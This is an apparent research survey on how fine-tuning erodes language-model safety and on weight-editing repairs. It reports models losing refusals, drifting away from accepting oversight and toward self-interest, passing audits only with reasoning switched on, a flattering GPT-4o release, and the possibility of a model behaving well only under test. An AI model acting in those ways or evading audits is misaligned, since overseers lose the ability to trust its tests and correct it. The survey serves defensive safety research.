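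Smaller audits of medical models illustrate such disagreement. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general-purpose counterpart, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. For MedGemma, the effect depended on model size. The paper found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training.

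*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compared three medical models with three general ones on advice to patients. The six models had similar average risk scores, all between 1.24 and 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 5. When the researchers scored six categories of risk separately, each medical model did better than its general counterpart in at least one, though Med42 improved only on dosing. OpenBioLLM is in both audits and appears less safe in the first than in the second. The audits may have tested different versions of the model, but they also measured different things.

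An ordinary test of medical skill may not reveal the safety damage from fine-tuning. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version that differed only in its medical fine-tuning. The tuned version did worse on every safety measure, including logical stability and fairness between demographic groups. Its failure rate in one stress test was about 50%, up from 27.3% before the medical training. Its scores on clean, well-written cases did not reveal these problems. This comparison isolates the effect of fine-tuning better than most, but it covers only one pair of models.

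Customer service data can do similar harm. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained open chat models with up to 8 billion weights on 5,000 real message pairs from booking support. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. On average, the original models strongly refused 42.6% of the requests, and the tuned ones less than 10%. The loss was worst when the messages still contained customers' personal details, and models trained on those messages also leaked such details, even when answering philosophical questions. Swapping the customer and agent roles in the training data reduced the leaks somewhat but didn't reliably restore refusals. Removing personal details before training is therefore worth doing for safety as well as privacy, although models trained without them also refused less than the originals.

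*Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested whether such results could reflect general damage, with the model getting worse at everything. It studied multilingual fine-tuning and measured drift with a guard model (a classifier that labels answers as safe or unsafe). One fine-tune had lowered the model's score on its own task from 6.32 to 5.89. When the researchers applied only a quarter of the weight update, the task score no longer fell detectably, but the unsafe rate in Korean still rose by 4.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 6.6). In the same run, the full update raised the rate by 14.1 points, while random updates of the same size had no detectable effect.

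In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to summarise news in one sentence. It became better at summarising, but its unsafe rate in Korean rose by 4.5 points. Developers therefore can't assume from a better task score that safety held. The unsafe rates come from a guard model's labels, so any mistakes it makes in Korean would affect them.

### How much a score moves by chance

Khan's contradictory benchmarks may have picked up real changes in different behaviours, but some of the disagreement could be noise. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how large this noise can be. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, five times each with different random seeds, which determine the random choices in a training run. They saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, for a total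 of 150 including those from a further experiment. For each checkpoint, they measured the share of SORRY-Bench requests it fulfilled.

Fine-tuning raised this share substantially for every combination of model and dataset, so the increase isn't due to chance, though its size varies by chance between runs. After four epochs on Dolly with identical data and settings, one copy of Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. If a developer tested one model with a repair and one without, and saw the rate fall from 82% to 73%, the difference could be due entirely to the random seed.

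Scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues put the same questions to the same model five times at temperature 0.7, which makes word choice partly random. The spread was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one tuned model might have found the opposite.

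In a further experiment, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. The training procedure was the same, but the answers contained little new for the model to learn, and it ended up much less harmful than after training on the human-written answers. Most of the harm seems to come from new content, which agrees with the results of the random updates in *Lost in Refusal*. The team also noticed that the benchmark counted all "fulfilled" requests alike, even though some answers to requests for hate speech were essentially harmless and others were highly toxic.

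Tests for emergent misalignment have a similar weakness. Domingues and colleagues dealt with the choice of judge by using two, from different companies, and averaging the changes they measured. They also checked whether their ranking of models survived other thresholds, from 10 to 50 for misalignment and from 30 to 70 for coherence. They measured each behaviour as

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

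so that a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.2, a fifth of the worst possible increase.

Even with the judges and thresholds fixed, the results depended heavily on the questions. Among the 104 models that Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned, 1,317 pairs had identical misalignment rates on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of those pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on Betley's questions but had shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. The eight questions did track the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, so they are a reasonable first test. But a low rate on them is poor evidence that a model hasn't become more deceptive. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some differences between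 models may come from the random seed.

### Calibrating a safety test

A laboratory checks a scale against itself and against known weights before trusting it. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, did the same for a behavioural test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The test has three parts:

- Thirty questions on self-interest, which ask whether the model would decline resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require.
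- Thirty questions on oversight, which ask whether it would accept being stopped or modified.
- Thirty-five harmful requests from HarmBench.

Each question in the first two parts comes in six wordings. A separate model classifies the replies, and the aligned rate is the share it labels as aligned. Drift is the difference between two models' aligned rates, in percentage points.

Kaplan created the test cases by deliberately making models worse. Kaplan fine-tuned two models on 6,000 medical questions and answers. Llama 3.1 8B always answers directly, while Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing first. Kaplan varied the share of subtly harmful answers in the training data from none to all, but kept the questions and the amount of training the same. Each version was compared with the one trained only on correct answers, so any difference should come from the harmful content rather than from fine-tuning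 itself.

Kaplan checked the scale by running the whole test twice on each of 40 combinations of model and settings, so the true difference between each pair of runs was zero. On self-interest, the two results typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance. A 3-point drop in a model's aligned rate after fine-tuning is therefore no larger than the differences often seen between runs of an unchanged model.

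Little of this noise came from the classifier, which gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies. In the main self-interest comparisons, the classifier accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, and the models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest. Adding questions would therefore make the test more precise, but using a better classifier would barely help.

How many questions are enough depends on the change that the auditor needs to detect. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the smallest change that the test would catch 80% of the time:

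minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. For a 95% chance of detection, an auditor multiplies the result by 1.29. The table gives the minimum detectable drift, in points, for some of Kaplan's comparisons.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
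| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful data vs correct data | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful data vs correct data | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: correct data vs no fine-tuning | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama: correct data vs no fine-tuning | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The test can detect smaller changes when a model's answers vary less. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, compared with about 63% for Llama. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a 5-point change in Llama would take about 30 × (10.8/5)², or 140 questions.

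Short refusal tests are common, but a test with 35 harmful requests would miss a 10-point fall in the refusal rate more often than not. This also explains an apparent conflict with Fraser's results. When Kaplan repeated three of the fine-tunes with new seeds, the results agreed within their margins of error, but the margins for refusals were wide enough to hide a 9-point gap like Fraser's.

Kaplan applies the same arithmetic to published misalignment rates, which for open models are often below 1%. To distinguish a rate p₁ from a rate p₂ with the same error limits, a study needs roughly

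n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent replies from each model. For 0.4% and 0.9%, n is about 4,000. Repeated answers to one question aren't independent, either. Sampling each of Betley's questions 100 times gives 800 answers, but there are still only eight questions, and a different eight might have produced a different rate. The 20% that Betley's team found for GPT-4o on those questions is far too large to be noise of this kind. A rise of half a point in a small open model could easily be.

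An overall score can also hide a real change. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, the fully harmful version of Qwen scored 2.6 points lower overall, a difference within the noise, but its self-interest score dropped by about 18 points. Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight for the main study because they had changed most, then wrote new questions for both so that a chance result in the first run couldn't carry over. On the new questions, the self-interest score dropped by 12 points.

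### Passing the test with reasoning switched on

When an audit finds no change, its readers need to know how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. If the interval runs from −3 to +1 points, the bound is ±3. With reasoning on, the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful advice was within ±3 points of the one trained on correct advice. A second judge, which graded the replies from 1 to 7, found no difference either. Kaplan then repeated the test with reasoning off.

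| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest drift: Qwen, reasoning on | Self-interest drift: Qwen, reasoning off | Self-interest drift: Llama | Harmful medical answers: Qwen, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers: Qwen, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% |
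| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning turned off, the same weights that had passed scored 30 points lower on self-interest and gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions. The bound of ±3 was correct, but it applied only to the model with reasoning on. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so a model could pass its audit in one configuration and go to customers in another.

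In the 25% row, the drift of −4.7 points was too small for 30 questions to detect, and Kaplan states that the test can't rule out a 5-point change there. A report of "no significant drift" would have been accurate, even though the model was already giving harmful answers to 8% of the medical questions.

Very little reasoning is needed to conceal the change. When Kaplan limited the 75% model to 256 tokens of reasoning, which usually cut it off partway, the drift shrank from 21 points to 5. In a separate run, replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots reduced the drift from 23 points to 15, though that effect is less certain. The model's answers don't seem to have hidden misaligned reasoning, because fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer.

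Kaplan offers two main explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mostly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also allow the original safety training to take effect again. Training on harmful answers that include reasoning would help distinguish these explanations, but nobody has reported that experiment on these models. A third possibility is that reasoning brings every version so close to a perfect score that the differences between them are hidden, but this can explain only part of a 30-point gap.

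The reasoning setting also matters for ordinary safety drift. After training on correct medical advice, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points with reasoning off and by 9 points, which is within the noise, with reasoning on. Llama's fell by 19 points. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons, but they agree with what Qi and colleagues found for harmless data in 2023.

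Kaplan also took internal readings with the code for the Maryland group's trait monitor. At 75% harmful data, Qwen's activations had shifted 71% as far in the power-seeking direction as they did at 100%. The self-interest shift with reasoning off was also 71% of its size at 100%. The activations therefore showed drift that the answers did not. However, training on correct advice alone had moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content then added, without making the answers less aligned. On some traits, two runs with different seeds could differ by about 20% of the full shift. A developer who sees one trait reading rise can conclude that the model has changed, but needs a matched run on harmless data to know whether the change is bad.

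The same applies to the behavioural test. Kaplan advises developers to fine-tune twice, with and without the questionable part of the data, and to run the test at least twice on both versions and the original. This doubles the cost of training. A buyer cannot do it, because they have only the finished model and can at best compare it with its base.

Kaplan's evidence comes from two small models and, for most doses, a single training run. The versions tested with reasoning on also ran on different servers, and readings of the unmodified model varied between servers by up to about 3 points, which the ±3 bound doesn't include. Two judges gave the questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. Answers didn't drift less on questions that looked more like a test, which is reassuring about accidental drift, but a model that deliberately behaved well during tests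 could still defeat an audit like this.

### Auditing agents and providers' checks

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can do better than a fixed list of questions because it has the customer's data as well as the finished model. Screening uploaded data catches only some harmful runs, so *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) uses an AI agent to inspect both the training data and the tuned model before deployment. It focuses mainly on customers who try to remove a model's safeguards using data that looks harmless, and shows that an agent can detect such fine-tuning.

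An agent's main attraction is that it can choose its questions after reading the data. After reading 6,000 code samples, it might well ask for answers formatted as code, the kind of cue that exposed hidden misalignment in the models Dubiński and colleagues tested. It could also adapt a conversation to the customer's field, which Khan's results suggest is necessary.

Nearly all of a provider's customers are harmless, so even an agent with a low false alarm rate could flag more harmless customers than attackers. The provider would then have to review each case or turn away paying customers. Accidental damage is harder to define, because the customer may have good intentions and harmless data, and the provider has to decide how large a drop in refusals it will tolerate.

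Microsoft's safety evaluation, as tianpan.co also notes, tests the tuned model itself, so the result applies to the weights that customers will use. But its categories of harmful content don't cover Kaplan's self-interest questions or the contradictory cases that the medically tuned Qwen failed on. So a customer whose model passes Microsoft's check still has to test it for the failures that matter in their own field, with the reasoning setting they intend to use.

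### What developers have disclosed

Developers run far more training than outsiders can audit, and they occasionally publish what went wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because it had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company later said that its standard evaluations and trials with users had looked good. Some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy.

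A case report like this shows that a failure occurred and that particular tests missed it. Readers can't estimate a failure rate from such reports, because the developer decides what to disclose and outsiders don't know how many other runs turned out well or went wrong unnoticed. The reports are also weak evidence about causes. A company may change its data, rewards and methods together between versions, and without the matched comparison model that Kaplan recommends, nobody can tell which change caused the failure.

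## Repairs that edit the weights

When a fine-tuned model fails a safety test, the developer can edit the weight update, or add another on top of it, to restore refusals and keep the new skill without starting again. Most of these edits take seconds or minutes. Many rely on the assumption that safety occupies its own part of the weights, which Ponkshe and colleagues dispute.

### Adding a safety vector

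The simplest edit is an addition. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced a method called RESTA, which computes

θ_repaired = θ_tuned + γ·δ_safe

where δ_safe is a safety vector and γ sets the strength of the repair. A chat model minus its base version would be one such vector, but it would also contain the training that made the model helpful. The team instead trained a copy of the chat model to answer 100 harmful questions, and subtracted the copy from the original:

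δ_safe = θ_chat − θ_unsafe

Suppose a model has only two weights, one that controls skill at the customer's task and one that controls safety. Both start at 0, and fine-tuning moves them to (4, −2), so the model has gained skill and lost safety. With γ = 1:

- The vector (0, 2) affects only safety. It gives (4, 0), a complete repair at no cost.
- The vector (−1, 2) also points partly along the task weight. It gives (3, 0), which restores safety but removes a quarter of the skill.

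The more safety a run has lost, the more skill the repair removes. If another customer's run ends at (4, −4), a provider with the vector (−1, 2) needs γ = 2 to restore safety, which moves the model to (2, 0) and removes half the skill. A provider that used γ = 2 for everyone would needlessly remove half the skill from the first customer's model too.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested RESTA, with γ = 0.5, on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning it on five ordinary datasets: instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, code, and school mathematics. The original model gave unsafe answers to 2.2% of the 550 questions in CatQA, a test they wrote. LoRA fine-tuning raised the average to 33.6%, and RESTA reduced it to 13.2%. In the fully fine-tuned models, RESTA reduced the average from 22.2% to 4.7%. It lowered task scores by an average of 0.8 points in the LoRA models and less than 0.1 in the fully fine-tuned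 models.

The 100 questions used to train the unsafe copy came from CatQA, so testing on CatQA favours the repair. But the vector also worked on HarmfulQA, which covers different topics. It cut the LoRA models' unsafe answers there from 18.2% to 5.9%. It worked less well in other languages. On a Vietnamese translation of CatQA, two LoRA models averaged 53.6% unsafe answers before the repair and 27.4% after it, compared with 10.2% for the original model. Developers whose users don't write in English should therefore test the repair in the languages those users write in.

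### Projecting selected layers

RESTA changes every weight that the safety vector touches. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, edit only selected layers and need no data, just the weights of the chat model and its base version. For each layer they compute

V = W_chat − W_base

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. They multiply the layer's LoRA update ΔW by C and compare the result with the update they started from. If

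cos(ΔW, CΔW) < τ

they replace ΔW with CΔW, and otherwise they leave the layer alone. A higher threshold τ changes more layers.

Hsu and colleagues interpret a low similarity as a sign that the update departs from the directions of the original safety training. However, projection doesn't distinguish movement along a direction from movement against it. In the two-weight example, an update of (0, −2) only removes safety, but it lies along the safety direction, so its similarity is 1 and it passes at any threshold. Projecting (4, −2) onto that direction gives (0, −2), which removes the skill without repairing the damage to safety.

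The method's success probably has more to do with shrinking the update. The exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, takes about 2.2 seconds to compute for one layer. Hsu and colleagues use C because it takes less than a hundredth of a second, but C also rescales each component of the update according to V's singular values. If these are 0.3 and 0.1, C keeps 28% of the update along one direction and 3% along the other, while the exact projection would keep both components in full.

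The results from projecting every layer fit this explanation. After LoRA training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 4.66 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, and 4.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality. The repair changed these scores to 1.055 and 6.34, close to the 1.058 and 6.31 the model had scored before the LoRA training. The repair therefore seems to have removed nearly everything the model learned from that training, which is desirable when all the training data is harmful.

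Safe LoRA can also undo training that the customer wanted. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, applied it to versions of Llama-2 that they had fully fine-tuned on mathematics and code. Mathematics accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.6%, and code accuracy from 19.0% to 11.9%. In Bhardwaj's tests, Llama-2 without any fine-tuning scored about the same, with 22.7% on mathematics and 11.6% on code.

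Projecting only a few layers gives a better trade-off. Hsu and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 chat conversations and their summaries. With τ = 0.35, the method changed 7 layers, about 11% of the total. The share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse fell from 45.5% to 8.8%, while its summarising score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. The original model's summarising score was 34%, so this time the repaired model kept most of the new skill. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed changes to about 35% of its layers. The share of harmful requests it did not refuse fell from 20.6% to 10.3%, and its summarising score fell from 49.4% to 49.0%.

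Safe LoRA also repaired drift from harmless data. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2 failed to refuse 86.7% of harmful requests, and the repair reduced this to 6.7%. In this case the fine-tuning had also made the model worse at general conversation, lowering its MT-Bench score from 6.31 to 5.06, and the repair raised the score to 5.62.

### Blending layers with a safer model

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use Hsu's similarity test to select layers, but instead of projecting them they blend in weights from a safer model. They train a second LoRA on harmful requests with safe answers, and wherever the similarity is below τ they compute

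ΔW_merged = α·ΔW_tuned + (1 − α)·ΔW_safe

With α = 0.8, a layer keeps 80% of the customer's update and takes the other 20% from the safe update. The developer needs the base and chat weights, plus at most 2,500 public safety examples to train the safe LoRA. The developer can reuse one safe LoRA for every model fine-tuned from the same original.

The table shows results for four chat models fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with no harmful data. The best settings had α between 0.7 and 0.8 and τ between 0.65 and 0.75, and merged 28 to 34 of the 56 to 64 LoRA layers in each model.

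| Model | Unsafe answers, original | Unsafe answers, before → after repair | Mathematics accuracy, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% | 27.8% → 7.5% | 27.4% → 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 28.3% → 8.8% | 78.2% → 78.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% | 25.3% → 8.2% | 70.1% → 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% | 22.1% → 10.1% | 77.0% → 78.4% |

Three of the four repaired models gave fewer unsafe answers than the original models, so the safe LoRA evidently adds new safety training as well as restoring the old.

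The objection that a projection ignores sign applies here too, but one of Djuhera's experiments suggests that the similarity test still selects useful layers. When the team chose layers by the size of the difference instead of its angle, Llama-3.1's mathematics accuracy fell to 42.1%, and 17.4% of its answers were still unsafe. The test may be selecting layers that can be edited with little loss of task accuracy, whether or not those layers caused the safety damage.

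### Resetting individual entries

Wu and colleagues developed a more selective method called IRR, for "identify, remove, recalibrate", which does take account of sign. It edits individual entries of the update instead of whole layers:

1. Compute a safety vector s by RESTA's method, using a copy of the model trained on 1,000 harmful questions and answers.
2. Mark every entry of the update δ that doesn't share the safety vector's sign, so that δᵢ·sᵢ ≤ 0.
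3. Score each marked entry by how strongly the original model's refusals depend on that weight: Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(refusal) / ∂θᵢ)² over the harmful questions.
4. Reset the ρ% of marked entries with the highest scores to their original values.
5. Adjust the remaining entries to compensate for any loss of task skill.

The method needs both the sign test and the score. In the two-weight example, the update (4, −2) opposes the flawed safety vector (−1, 2) in both entries, so the sign test alone would mark the task weight as unsafe too. But refusals don't depend on the task weight, so its score is zero. Resetting the higher-scoring half of the marked entries changes only the safety weight and gives (4, 0), a result RESTA could not reach with the same vector.

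For the final step, Wu and colleagues borrow a formula from research on shrinking neural networks. When they remove an entry of size δᵢ, they change the weights by

−(δᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) · (column i of H⁻¹)

where H describes how changes to different weights combine to affect the layer's output on examples of the customer's task. Suppose the columns of H⁻¹ are (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), and the method removes an update of 2 from the first weight. The change is −2 × (1, −0.5) = (−2, 1). The first weight returns to its original value, and the second rises by 1 to take over part of its work.

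The team fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three tasks and measured its safety on plain harmful requests and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

| Training data | Share of marked entries reset (ρ) | Safe answers to harmful requests | Safe answers to jailbreaks | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60% | 80.1% → 99.6% | 35.3% → 79.7% | 43.1% → 42.9% |
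| Code | 10% | 70.0% → 99.0% | 27.4% → 81.1% | 19.02% → 18.96% |
| Chinese instructions | 80% | 90.1% → 98.8% | 56.2% → 85.3% | 36.9% → 37.1% |

On the same three models, RESTA achieved similar safety on plain requests but lowered the task scores by 1.1, 4.1 and 3.8 points. The worked example predicts this drop for a vector that overlaps with the task.

When Wu and colleagues reset randomly chosen entries instead, the model lost much more task skill for the same gain in safety. Skipping the compensation step made only a small difference. Only that step uses the customer's data, and eight examples worked about as well as 1,000. With 64 examples, repairing a 7-billion-weight LoRA model took 68 seconds on one A100 chip, while fine-tuning it took more than an hour and a half. The main practical difficulty is choosing ρ. The values in the table range from 10% to 80%, so a developer with a new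 task would have to try several and test each result.

### Transplanting neurons

*NLSR* (2024) applies a similar idea to neurons, the units within a layer that each produce one number. The method first builds a reference model by amplifying the safety features of the original, and finds the neurons in it that matter most for safe answers. It then compares these neurons with their counterparts in the tuned model:

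if similarity(n_tuned, n_reference) < threshold, replace n_tuned with n_reference

All other neurons keep their fine-tuned weights. The method adds no safety examples to the customer's training run. In the paper's comparison on school mathematics, it had the best results for both harmfulness and accuracy.

A transplant can restore only the safety that the reference model has. The paper tested models that had received different kinds of safety training before the damage. The model that had learned safety only from supervised examples had a harmfulness score of 53.3% after fine-tuning and still had 46.6% after the repair, worse than the models trained on human preferences. A developer should therefore check how safe the reference model is before transplanting parts from it.

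### Averaging with the original model

The methods so far need a safety vector, a base model or a safer reference. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) uses only the model from before fine-tuning, which anyone who ran the fine-tuning already has, and no safety data:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)·θ_original + λ·θ_tuned

This is the same as keeping a fraction λ of the update. In the two-weight example, λ = 0.5 turns (4, −2) into (2, −1), which halves both the gain and the damage. The method can do better than that only if behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights. The safety basin that Peng and colleagues described would help, because a model that moves back inside the basin should recover its refusals all at once. However, *Lost in Refusal* found that even a quarter of one update raised the unsafe rate in Korean.

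Djuhera and colleagues tested a variant of this merge at a strength of 0.5, and the results depended on the model. For Llama-2 fine-tuned on mathematics, the merge reduced unsafe answers from 27.8% to 9.5% and accuracy from 27.4% to 25.9%. Compared with the original model's scores, it recovered about 80% of the lost safety and gave up about 31% of the gain in accuracy. For Qwen-2.5, the merge reduced unsafe answers from 22.1% to 17.7% and accuracy from 77.0% to 65.7%, recovering 56% of the lost safety and giving up 50% of the gain. That is hardly better than the proportional trade in the two-weight example.

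Merging is still a sensible first repair to try, because a developer can produce models for several values of λ in minutes and test each one. It is less suitable when the fine-tuning taught the model a great deal, because merging could then undo more useful learning.

### Repairing during quantization

Many developers already quantize a finished model before deploying it, storing its numbers as small integers to save memory and speed up computation. The software has to choose how to scale the numbers before rounding them and where to cut off extreme values. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes these choices in a way that also restores safety.

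They start with the original chat model. For each layer they train a simple classifier, w·h + b, that gives a positive score when the activation h comes from a harmful prompt and a negative score when it comes from a harmless one. This takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor for a 7-billion-weight model, and the same classifiers work for every model fine-tuned from that original. They then quantize the tuned model one layer at a time, choosing the scales and cut-offs that minimise

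‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖² for harmless prompts

λ · log(1 + exp(−(w·ĥ + b))) for harmful prompts

where the hats mark quantized values and λ sets the weight given to safety. The harmless prompts keep the layer's output close to what it was. The harmful prompts push the activations back to the side of the boundary where the original model put them. An activation exactly on the boundary costs 0.69λ, and one with a score of 3 costs only 0.05λ.

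Recognising harm and refusing are partly separate inside a model, as Zhao and colleagues found, so restoring the boundary might not have restored refusals. In these experiments it did. Tan and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune chat models on data that was one-tenth malicious, then quantized the weights and activations to 8 bits:

| Model | Training data | Unsafe answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
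| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 44.2% → 8.7% | 48.3% → 47.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | School mathematics | 21.5% → 3.5% | 27.3% → 26.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | Film-review sentiment | 56.5% → 12.7% | 94.1% → 93.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Alpaca | 67.1% → 4.0% | 68.8% → 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 60.4% → 5.8% | 74.3% → 72.8% |

Repairing a 7-billion-weight model took about 40 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Because the method handles one layer at a time, it needed 7 GB of memory, compared with 28 GB for the LoRA fine-tuning. It requires the original chat model and a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, but no written refusals.

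Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning on contaminated data. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca with nothing malicious added, only 3.1% of its answers were unsafe, so the repair had little to fix. It reduced the rate to 0.8%. The method is also most useful to developers who intend to quantize anyway, since it repairs and compresses the model in a single step.

### Learning a patch in advance

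A company that runs a fine-tuning service can't predict how badly each customer's data will damage the model, so it can't choose one repair strength that suits everyone. Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *TRACE* by applying RESTA at increasing strengths to two Llama-3.1-8B models, one trained on harmful examples and the other on harmless conversation summaries. As the strength increased, the first model's safe answers rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the second model's summarising score fell from 50.4% to 6.3%.

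They therefore tried to find a better vector, which they call a patch, by training it to repair simulated damage. Their method, TRACE, starts from the original chat model with weights θ and an empty LoRA patch φ, then alternates between two steps.

1. Switch the patch off and damage the model a little, by training it on harmful answers and ordinary tasks: θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁; harmful answers, ordinary tasks).
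2. Freeze the damaged model, switch the patch on and train only the patch, on refusals and ordinary tasks: φₜ = φₜ₋₁ − η′∇L(θₜ + φₜ₋₁; refusals, ordinary tasks).

Here L is the usual training loss, and η and η′ are learning rates. The model gets steadily worse, and the patch has to keep working at each stage. When training ends, the company discards the damaged model and adds the finished patch to every customer's model at full strength:

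θ_deployed = θ_customer + φ

The team used 5,000 harmful examples and 5,000 ordinary ones, and paired every harmful question with the same one-sentence refusal. They then fully fine-tuned two models on data they had not used to make the patch. They tested the models on StrongReject, a separate set of harmful requests. For the mixed datasets, the table also gives the task score.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B: safe answers | Llama-3.1-8B: task score | Qwen3.5-9B: safe answers | Qwen3.5-9B: task score |
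|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 18% → 100% | – | 3% → 100% | – |
| 500 harmful examples | 10% → 100% | – | 5% → 100% | – |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 11% → 100% | – | 2% → 100% | – |
| Conversation summaries plus harmful examples | 11% → 100% | 47% → 47% | 2% → 98% | 50% → 50% |
| Database queries plus harmful examples | 20% → 98% | 76% → 77% | 4% → 94% | 77% → 78% |
| School mathematics plus harmful examples | 12% → 100% | 40% → 40% | 1% → 100% | 59% → 57% |

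The patch needed training on a series of damaged models to work. With a patch trained only on the undamaged model, 16% of answers were safe. With one trained only on the final, most damaged model, 9% were safe, no better than with no repair. When either step left out ordinary tasks, the model kept repeating the same tokens. The full patch lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, from 68.3% to 68.0%.

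The quality of the vector seems to matter more than the rule for adding it. When Li and colleagues used their patch as RESTA's safety vector, the two test models reached 97.8% safe answers and a summarising score of 46.3%. The patch did not improve Safe LoRA, probably because that method uses the vector only to guide projection and doesn't add it to the weights.

Training the patch took about 21 minutes on a machine with eight H800 chips, and adding it to a customer's model took 0.4 seconds. With the patch, at least 98.7% of answers were safe even when customers trained for up to 30 epochs.

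These results provide little evidence about safety drift, because every model with a reported safety score had trained on at least some harmful examples. The paper reports only task scores for the models trained on harmless data alone. The size of the damage also depends on the measure used. When models had trained on 500 harmful examples and had not been repaired, a safety classifier labelled at most 10% of their answers as safe, but a second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, counted 58% as refusals. After the repair, the judge counted 96% as refusals. The classifier also showed an improvement, but of a very different size.

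### Damage, settings and scores from the same team

Apart from a few retests by rival teams, the researchers who proposed each repair also damaged the models, chose the settings and scored the results. Nearly all the damaged models are fresh fine-tunes of open chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights. A repair that subtracts or projects a single clean update may work less well on medical or legal models like those Khan and colleagues audited.

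The choice of settings is a more serious problem, because a team that sees the test results can pick the settings that score best. Djuhera and colleagues trained several safe LoRAs, kept the one with the fewest unsafe answers on two tests, and then used the same two tests to score the repair. Hsu and colleagues projected every layer when they knew the training data was entirely harmful and 7 layers when it was mostly summaries. A company that doesn't know what is wrong with a customer's model can't choose the number of layers this way. TRACE avoids part of this problem by using the same patch at the same strength for every model.

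Safe LoRA worked well in its original tests but failed in a later study. Hsu and colleagues used it to reduce failures to refuse from 95.8% to 3.0% in a model trained on harmful examples from a dataset called PureBad. When Li and colleagues applied it to a model trained on PureBad, safe answers went from 10% to 8%. They had used a newer model, full fine-tuning and five times as many harmful examples, and had kept the threshold at 0.35 instead of projecting every layer. Any of these differences could explain the failure, and a developer who relied on the original result would have had no warning of it.

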